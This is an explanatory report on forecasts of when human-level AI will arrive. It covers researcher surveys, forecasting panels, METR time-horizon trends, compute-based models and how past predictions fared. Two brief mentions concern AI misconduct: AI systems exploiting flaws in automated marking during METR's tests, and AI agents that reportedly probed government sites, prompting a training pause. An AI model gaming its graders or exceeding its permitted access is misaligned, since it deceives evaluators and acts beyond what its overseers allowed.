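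Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of the same one. Giving them equal weight, he gets a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He urges writers to quote the 20% and 80% dates and omit the 50% date. If respondents understood the questions as being about different events, the combined curve doesn't forecast either one. But reporting the results separately lets writers choose between them, and they nearly always choose the earlier date. He checked 20 articles that cite the survey, and seven quoted at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh gave both.

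This also weakens one of the bounds that a school planner might use. If human-level AI should come no later than HLMI, then 2047, the date researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, looks like an outer limit. But human-level AI should also come no later than full automation, and the same researchers put that at 2116, 69 years later. Nobody showed them both dates and asked which one they would defend.

### Who replies, and how well they can forecast

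In 2023, 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, which is not unusually low for such a large survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but rates of about 10% were typical when more than 20,000 people were invited. They also checked for bias and report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the traits they could compare, but they couldn't check whether the people who didn't reply held different opinions.

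One reader of Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a web forum post summarizing the survey's results, suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had never opened the survey. If people who think high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is remote also ignored it, the published date is too early. The method averages probabilities, so the possible error is easy to calculate. The 15% who replied gave HLMI an average 50% chance by 2047. If the other 85% would have averaged 40%, the figure for everyone would be about 42%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of a related bias in who becomes an AI researcher, which may lead surveys to over-represent people who are optimistic about the field.

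Another gap in the sample may instead push the date later. Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the latest round, because their employers now publish less in the venues AI Impacts uses to draw up its list. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found the academics more sceptical than the company researchers about AI setting off explosive growth. A survey that reaches mostly academics may therefore give later dates than one that includes more company staff. Company researchers see new systems first, but their employers benefit when people believe progress is rapid.

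Geography matters too. In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

Knowing the technology doesn't make AI researchers good at predicting when it will reach a distant goal. Grace and colleagues say they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, and that experts in other subjects have often forecast badly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, gives the respondents' median career length as only six years, yet the survey asked them to judge the next several decades. In 2023, when respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, perhaps because people see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's.

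Many researchers also seem not to realise how much they disagree. Only 10% of those who answered a question about it thought their view on the timing of HLMI differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's. But when Adamczewski combined the answers on tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents gave chances of automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%. The wording of the questions explains some of this spread, but not all.

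The best argument for using the surveys anyway is that individual mistakes can cancel out in a large average if some people err towards early dates and others towards late ones. But the large effects of wording suggest that many respondents share some mistakes, which averaging won't remove. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people with early dates for HLMI predicted about as well as people with late ones, so short-term accuracy hasn't shown which group to trust either.

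### Panels that answer again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to solve some of these problems with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, who supply the forecasting skill that AI researchers may lack. Because the institute can survey the same people again, it can see whether individuals change their minds. The same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. The average rating rose in both groups, but more among the superforecasters.

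*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's forecasts of when AGI will arrive, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To meet the paper's 90th-percentile standard for AGI, a system must be on sale and outperform professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. A footnote describes the standard differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it is not entirely clear how high the standard was.

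The institute first asked panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked them to assume that this would happen and say when. The median expert gave an 80% chance. If it does happen, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' 2050 date for AGI leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI this century. Multiplying each probability in the second part by 80% accounts for that chance.

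| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and their overall median falls between 2050 and 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance in the middle column reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That 62.5% is halfway between the column's figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is about 2057 if the probability rises steadily between those years. The superforecasters' overall chance by 2047 is also about 40%.

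These results are approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians across the panel and may come from different people. In a hypothetical panel of three, Ana gives AGI a 95% chance of coming before 2100 and, if it does, a 30% chance of coming by 2050. Ben gives 80% and 70%, and Chloe gives 50% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the real panel, and multiplying them gives 40%. But the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 29% for Ana, 56% for Ben and 25% for Chloe, so the true median is 29%. Multiplying the medians gives the right answer if the people most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That is plausible, but an exact figure would require each panellist's own pair of answers.

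Questions about what a panel will agree on are also easy to misreport. In another LEAP question, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% probability that rapid progress would happen. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the web forum post announcing the panel, records an objection from a reader called titotal and the correction that followed. The two statements can differ greatly, because someone who was sure that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would see almost no chance of a majority choosing it. The AGI question avoids this confusion by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

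LEAP's AGI is easier to reach than HLMI in several ways. It involves no physical work, it can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, and it can cost more than a person. A consistent group of forecasters would expect it sooner, but the panel's overall median of about 2057 is 15 years later than the AI Impacts survey's 2042, even though the panellists had seen over a year more of AI progress. The definitions can't easily explain this gap, so it probably comes from who was asked or how the question was posed. LEAP includes economists and superforecasters as well as AI researchers, and requiring most of a panel to agree that AGI exists could add years to the date.

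The panel's experts also disagree widely with each other. The 2026 review of forecasting methods cites LEAP's 2025 results on whether, by 2040, AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard mathematical questions. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

### Quick polls and open platforms

Researchers gave much earlier dates in an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, which surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 46.6% thought AGI already exists or will within two years, and 66% within five, so the median answer was three to five years. Of all respondents, 52.4% thought reaching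 AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. A "wide range" is a much lower bar than LEAP's "every" occupation, and some people understandably think current systems have cleared it. Each person also picked a single period instead of spreading probability over many years, so the poll does not measure how sure anyone was. With only 103 respondents, it is weak evidence about the whole field, though it is much more recent than the AI Impacts survey.

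Metaculus instead lets volunteers spread their probability over the possible dates and revise it whenever they like. The site combines these forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and displays the median. It rewards accuracy by scoring people once the answer to a question is known, so it can't yet reward anyone for a good forecast about AGI. The median can change within days of a new AI model's release, while AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its latest answers. Fast changes are useful only if the news justifies them. People who choose to forecast AGI in their spare time may also find it more plausible than most people do.

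Metaculus forecasts weakly general AI in 2028 and the first general system in 2032, far earlier than LEAP's dates. Much of the gap may come from their different targets, since a system could meet even the stronger Metaculus criteria without being able to do most office jobs. LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047 for a system that outperforms top professionals in all office jobs, assuming it arrives this century.

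## Extrapolating trends and building models

People who extrapolate a trend pick a measure of AI's ability, work out how fast it has been growing, and calculate when it will reach a level that they equate with human ability. They have to show these steps, so other people can check each one and see which ones the date depends on. People who answer surveys or forecast on Metaculus rarely have to show how they arrived at a date.

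The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has been doubling every few months. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has relied heavily on this trend to forecast some of the earliest dates for human-level AI.

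### Measuring a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. These people have no prior knowledge of the specific task, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new recruit two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

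An AI system then attempts each task six times. Software marks the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the AI exploited a flaw in the marking. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. If h were 12 hours and β were 1, the system would have a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task, so its 80% time horizon would be three hours.

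The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of a given length, and an AI can be much more reliable on some of them than on others. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at how the model did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes.

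Finally, METR plots each system's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling has the same height. Steady doubling therefore makes a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The table shows how far the horizon has risen. The first three rows come from METR's January update (METR, 2026). The range for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

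| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | not reported |

The intervals widened as the AI improved because METR was running out of tasks that the systems failed, which it needs to find their limits. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR also had few measured human times for long tasks. Its January set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

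In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The measurements include much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The work-week figure for Astra comes from this update, which also put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The choice of tasks affects these numbers a good deal. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The growth rate also depends on the starting date, as METR gives a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 196 days for the whole record.

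Multiplying the horizon by ten isn't equally hard everywhere on the scale, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain some of the rapid growth in 2024, when the leading systems were in that range. It can't explain the later growth, because GPT-5's horizon was already 3.6 hours in August 2025. Thirteen months later, Astra's was about 40 hours, which works out at a doubling every 3.7 months.

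### Carrying the trend forward

To extrapolate, a forecaster divides the target horizon by the current one and works out how many doublings that increase takes. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. A work year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away.

The dates then depend on the doubling time. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The table starts from February 2026 and compares a doubling time of four months with METR's long-run figure of 196 days.

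| Target | Doublings from 12 hours | At 4 months each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 3.8 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | July 2028 | January 2030 |
| 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.7 | April 2030 | late 2032 |

Astra provides a rough check on how fast the horizon is doubling. Doubling every four months would have taken it from 12 hours in February to about 40 hours, a work week, in September, while doubling every 196 days would have taken it to only about 25 hours. The recent evidence favours the faster rate, although METR measured the two systems with different sets of tasks.

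Errors in the starting point also change the date. At the faster rate, the horizon would reach a work month in October 2027 if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, but should have reached it in July 2026 if the true horizon was 66 hours. METR's first extrapolation, reported in Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), put the date between late 2028 and early 2031. The estimates have since moved more than a year earlier because growth sped up.

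### Where the trend would have to end

None of these targets is human-level AI. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do a day of anyone's job. Its tasks come mostly from programming and related work, they have clear instructions, and software can mark them. Most jobs involve other people, knowledge built up over months, and results that software can't score. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a single system's horizon could be a week in one field and minutes in another.

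A long task, in METR's sense, is one where each step depends on what came before, such as tracking down faults in a complicated system. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a long task, because a thousand people could share them out. It's hard to say how much of a teacher's year, or anyone's, is one long task of this kind and how much is many short ones.

Toby Ord objects that a trend can't be used to date AGI unless someone knows what level it has to reach. AI has repeatedly gone from poor to near-perfect scores on a benchmark, only for people to notice another ability it lacked. There might be one more such ability to master, or ten. Ord argues that even if METR's trend continued perfectly, nobody knows which time horizon would amount to AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made a similar complaint in 2025, when many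 readers took METR's first results to mean that AGI would arrive within five years.

Fast doubling makes the exact threshold for human-level AI matter less. Raising it from tasks that take a month of work to tasks that take a whole career makes the target 480 times longer, but if task length doubles every four months, that adds just under three years. Someone who is sure that human-level AI lies somewhere on this scale can be very unsure where and still get a fairly narrow range of dates. This reasoning fails if some necessary ability isn't on the scale at all. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, and testing a successor on longer programming tasks may never show whether it has learned to do so.

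The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem, because no score on it represents human-level ability. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale by jointly estimating how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. Systems that took different tests can then be compared, much as an exam board compares candidates who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that this index and several other measures began rising faster in 2024, at about the time the first reasoning models came out. The index is a good way to see whether progress is speeding up, and it draws on more kinds of test than METR's horizon does.

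### From brains to automated coders

Before there was a trend in AI performance to extrapolate, forecasters used biology to set a target. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train an AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and when someone could afford it. She compared the training with several natural processes, which she called biological anchors.

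Cotra's smallest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. If a brain carries out 10^15 operations a second and takes about 10^9 seconds (32 years) to reach full adult ability, the total is 10^24 operations. Her largest anchor was all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10^41 operations. Other anchors fell in between. She weighted each anchor, then projected how fast chips would become cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger. The result was an even chance by about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

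The method's main weakness is that its largest anchor is 10^17 times its smallest. The predicted date therefore depends heavily on how the anchors are weighted, and there is little evidence for choosing the weights. It's also unclear why training a machine should take about as much computation as raising a child or evolving a species.

Forecasters have mostly replaced these comparisons with measurements of what AI can do. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, calls the time horizon the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. She published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, and within weeks she thought her predictions about software engineering were much too cautious.

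The AI Futures model, from the AI Futures Project, keeps Cotra's idea that AI needs a certain amount of computation but uses AI's record to estimate how much. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. A new method that halves the computation needed for the same result counts as much as doubling the number of chips. The model works roughly as follows:

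1. It projects growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers.
2. It turns these into a projection of effective compute.
3. It estimates how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need. This is AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
4. It lets AI speed up research as it improves, so that effective compute grows faster than chips and people alone would allow.

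The third step used to rely on METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three years for an automated coder, but cut that to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it's unclear what horizon would be enough for an automated coder, or whether any finite one would.

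They also say that people disagree strongly about whether doublings get easier as the horizon grows. As a simplified example, suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings would then take no more than 40 months in total (4 ÷ 0.1), so AI could handle tasks of any length by June 2029, counting from February 2026. If every doubling took four months instead, the horizon would have doubled ten times by then, to about 12,000 hours, or six working years.

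For these reasons, the August version added two other ways to set the requirement, coding uplift and revenue. Lifland and colleagues prefer uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. They subtract 1 from the uplift and extrapolate the remainder. If an engineer works 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5. Doubling it to 1 means she works twice as fast, and doubling it again to 2 means she works three times as fast. The forecaster extends the trend until the uplift matches what an automated coder would provide.

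Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the April update, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August their forecasts moved slightly earlier. The automated coder is a narrower milestone than human-level AI, because a company could stop needing human programmers and still need people to decide what to research, run the business and deal with customers.

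In November the group turned to more demanding milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other, would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In cognitive work, that milestone is at least as demanding as human-level AI, because the AI has to beat top experts at virtually everything.

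A report by METR on research at Anthropic prompted most of the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. So they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Also requiring a speed-up by a factor of 1.2 in May made the dates later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

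The model gave its surviving futures such a low probability beforehand that it may be wrong in other ways too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the errors but couldn't reach firm conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed their shift towards earlier dates but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

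### Whether compute and spending keep growing

Both METR's trend and the AI Futures model reflect years in which companies rapidly increased the computing power they used. Ord doubts this can last. Part of the growth came from higher spending and from shifting existing chip production to AI, and neither can continue indefinitely. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also expect growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow, not counting any help from AI.

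The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. Since 2024, developers have put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever worked. While reinforcement learning uses only a small share of a company's computing power, that share can grow quickly, so spending on it can grow much faster than the total. A company could raise the share from 1% to 32% in five doublings without buying more chips, but it would then have less than two doublings left. The post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

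That slowdown hadn't shown up by November 2026, when METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months. METR also saw no evidence at Anthropic that limits in algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion.

A slowdown would delay distant targets more than near ones. Starting from Astra's 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon reaches a work year in May 2028. If the doubling time went back to 196 days at the start of 2028, that date would slip only to August, while the date for reaching a 40-year career would slip from December 2029 to July 2031.

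### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could also speed up. If a company hands much of its coding and experimenting to AI, it finishes its next model sooner. That model does more of the work, which speeds up development of the one after it. People call this recursive self-improvement when AI can do it with little or no human help.

The best evidence so far is METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding, that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on its own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Its best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about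 80% of the speed-up.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes serious limits in the report. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it cut most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. But METR may have underestimated future progress if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

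Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect, saying in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even a large rise in individual productivity could leave the company only twice as fast. If coding takes up half of a project and AI makes it 12 times as fast, the other half still takes as long as before, so the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. A stronger model would then help mainly by taking over the other half.

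Whether AI can improve itself depends largely on what researchers call taste, the judgement to pick a promising question, design a good experiment and interpret the result. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks full self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he relied partly on a new test, TasteVal, which compared AI with 24 human experts on eight tasks from AI development. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost. But the test doesn't measure how well AI chooses a problem, and Clark's company benefits from the belief that its models are improving quickly.

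In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam draws the opposite conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. He argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of the research tasks that AI can complete in real work. A constant gap would only delay the predicted progress. If AI could always complete tasks 32 times as long on benchmarks as in real work, real work would be five doublings behind, or about a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. But Naam argues that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

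Naam and METR may both be right, because they measured different things at different companies. METR estimated how fast scores on checkable tests were rising at Anthropic, which hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's about its everyday work. The dispute matters a great deal for the AI Futures forecasts, because if Naam is right, the AI that is supposed to speed up research has much further to go before it can do the research itself.

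### From checkable answers to everything else

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a model can practise millions of times without anyone reading the results. A computer cannot check in the same way whether a new research direction is worth pursuing, and it may take years to find out. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

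*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR had models design new tests of AI for its November update, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results contrast sharply with the week-long time horizon in software, though they cover only two kinds of task and METR's own staff judged the designs.

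Epoch AI found a similar gap in office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These results show that AI is behind on such work, but it may still be improving. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential growth from different starting points. If judgement follows the same pattern, AI will acquire it later, and how much later will depend on how far behind it is now. But those other fields also had tests that could be scored. When an ability is harder to score, its growth is harder to measure, and developers find it harder to train for. Trend models are therefore likely to be more reliable for programming and mathematics than for work such as teaching or nursing.

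### If developers slow down deliberately

Lifland and colleagues' November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, an assumption that looked less safe by the end of 2026 than at the start. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September it stopped training them again (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for all the leading laboratories to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, disagreed.

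A pause of this kind has little effect on a long-range forecast. If one company stops for two weeks, its progress slips by at most two weeks, and its competitors carry on. OpenAI's second pause did not delay its products for long. The company launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), less than eight weeks after the pause became public. The launch date doesn't show when training resumed.

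A lasting limit on the pace would matter far more. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 to 7.2 months in September 2026 and stayed there, the horizon would reach a work year in January 2030 instead of May 2028. There has been some movement towards such limits. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei published a second essay, setting out what AI legislation should contain, and that OpenAI proposed a measure of its models' progress that could help regulate the pace. Neither is a binding limit, and a forecaster has to guess how likely one is. If she gives it a 20% chance, a fifth of her distribution should follow the slower path.

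Outsiders can also mistake a slowdown in releases for a slowdown in research. METR's public trend uses released models, but its report on Anthropic covered three unreleased models stronger than any on sale. If companies held such models back for longer, the public trend would flatten even if research continued at full speed. Schools would get the technology later, and the trend would become a worse guide to what the laboratories could already do.

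## Checking how past forecasts turned out

Forecasts from surveys, panels and models for when human-level AI, or something close to it, will arrive range from 2027 to the next century. A planner who can't judge the arguments behind these dates can still check how accurate the same people or methods have been in the past. People have been predicting human-level AI too early since the 1950s. In the past few years, though, AI has passed particular tests much sooner than good forecasters expected.

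### How to score a forecast

One dry day doesn't prove a forecaster wrong for giving rain a 70% chance, but if she says 70% on a hundred different days, it should rain on about 70 of them. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

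The Brier score also rewards forecasters for committing themselves. Write the probability as a number between 0 and 1, subtract it from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The average over all the questions is the score. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. Here are two forecasters who answered the same two questions:

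| Forecaster | Chance given to an event that happened | Chance given to an event that didn't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 80% | 30% | (0.2² + 0.3²) ÷ 2 = 0.065 |
| Tom | 50% | 50% | (0.5² + 0.5²) ÷ 2 = 0.25 |

Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A 60% forecast for something that doesn't happen scores 0.36, and a 99% forecast scores 0.98. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports scores for AI models that forecast real events. The best model tested, GPT-4.5 from early 2025, scored 0.101, and superforecasters did modestly better. A forecaster who gave 68% to every outcome that occurred would score about 0.10. Scores are only comparable when people answer the same questions, since some questions are much easier than others.

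Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2047. Even in 2047, someone who gave human-level AI a 50% chance of existing by then will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not it exists, so the score won't measure her skill. The only way to test her sooner is to check what she predicted in writing for dates that have already passed, such as test results, prices or company revenues.

### Dates that came and went

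In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer would pass his conversation test about 30% of the time. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach thought human-level AI was very close. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of such predictions, cites both. It used a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range, or the year to which someone gave even odds.

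The predicted dates varied widely, often by 50 years, but they tended to fall 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Of the 62 predictions that the study classed as expert, 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that a date about 20 years away makes a researcher's work seem important without risking being proved wrong during her career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. It failed, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

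The study became known for finding that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. That finding rested on a spreadsheet mistake, as Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column that the two researchers read as "is this person an expert?" actually recorded how the person had reached the date, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were therefore on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the data by group:

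| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, and people who work on AGI are the most optimistic. Armstrong thought the clustering still appeared in every group except "everyone else", though he called the data incredibly sparse. His new window is also 15 years wide instead of ten, so it would include more predictions by chance.

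Published predictions are a biased sample, because people who expect something dramatic are more likely to write about it. AI researchers' reputation for having always been wildly optimistic comes in large part from the few who made public predictions. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled computer scientists, reaching about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most respondents correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count the whole poll as one prediction.

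Researchers don't always say "20 years". In AI Impacts' surveys, the date by which respondents saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) went from 45 years away to about 18 in eight years, so they had changed their minds. The latest date does fall in the suspicious range around 20 years, which is a reason to examine it more closely but doesn't make it wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala's more lasting point is that experts become good at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right, and no one predicting the first human-level AI has had that feedback. Forecasters can partly make up for this by breaking the problem into parts and testing themselves on those that can be checked. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five well-known cases and concluded that experts were generally overconfident,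 and that models did better than experts' unaided judgement.

### Tests that AI passed early

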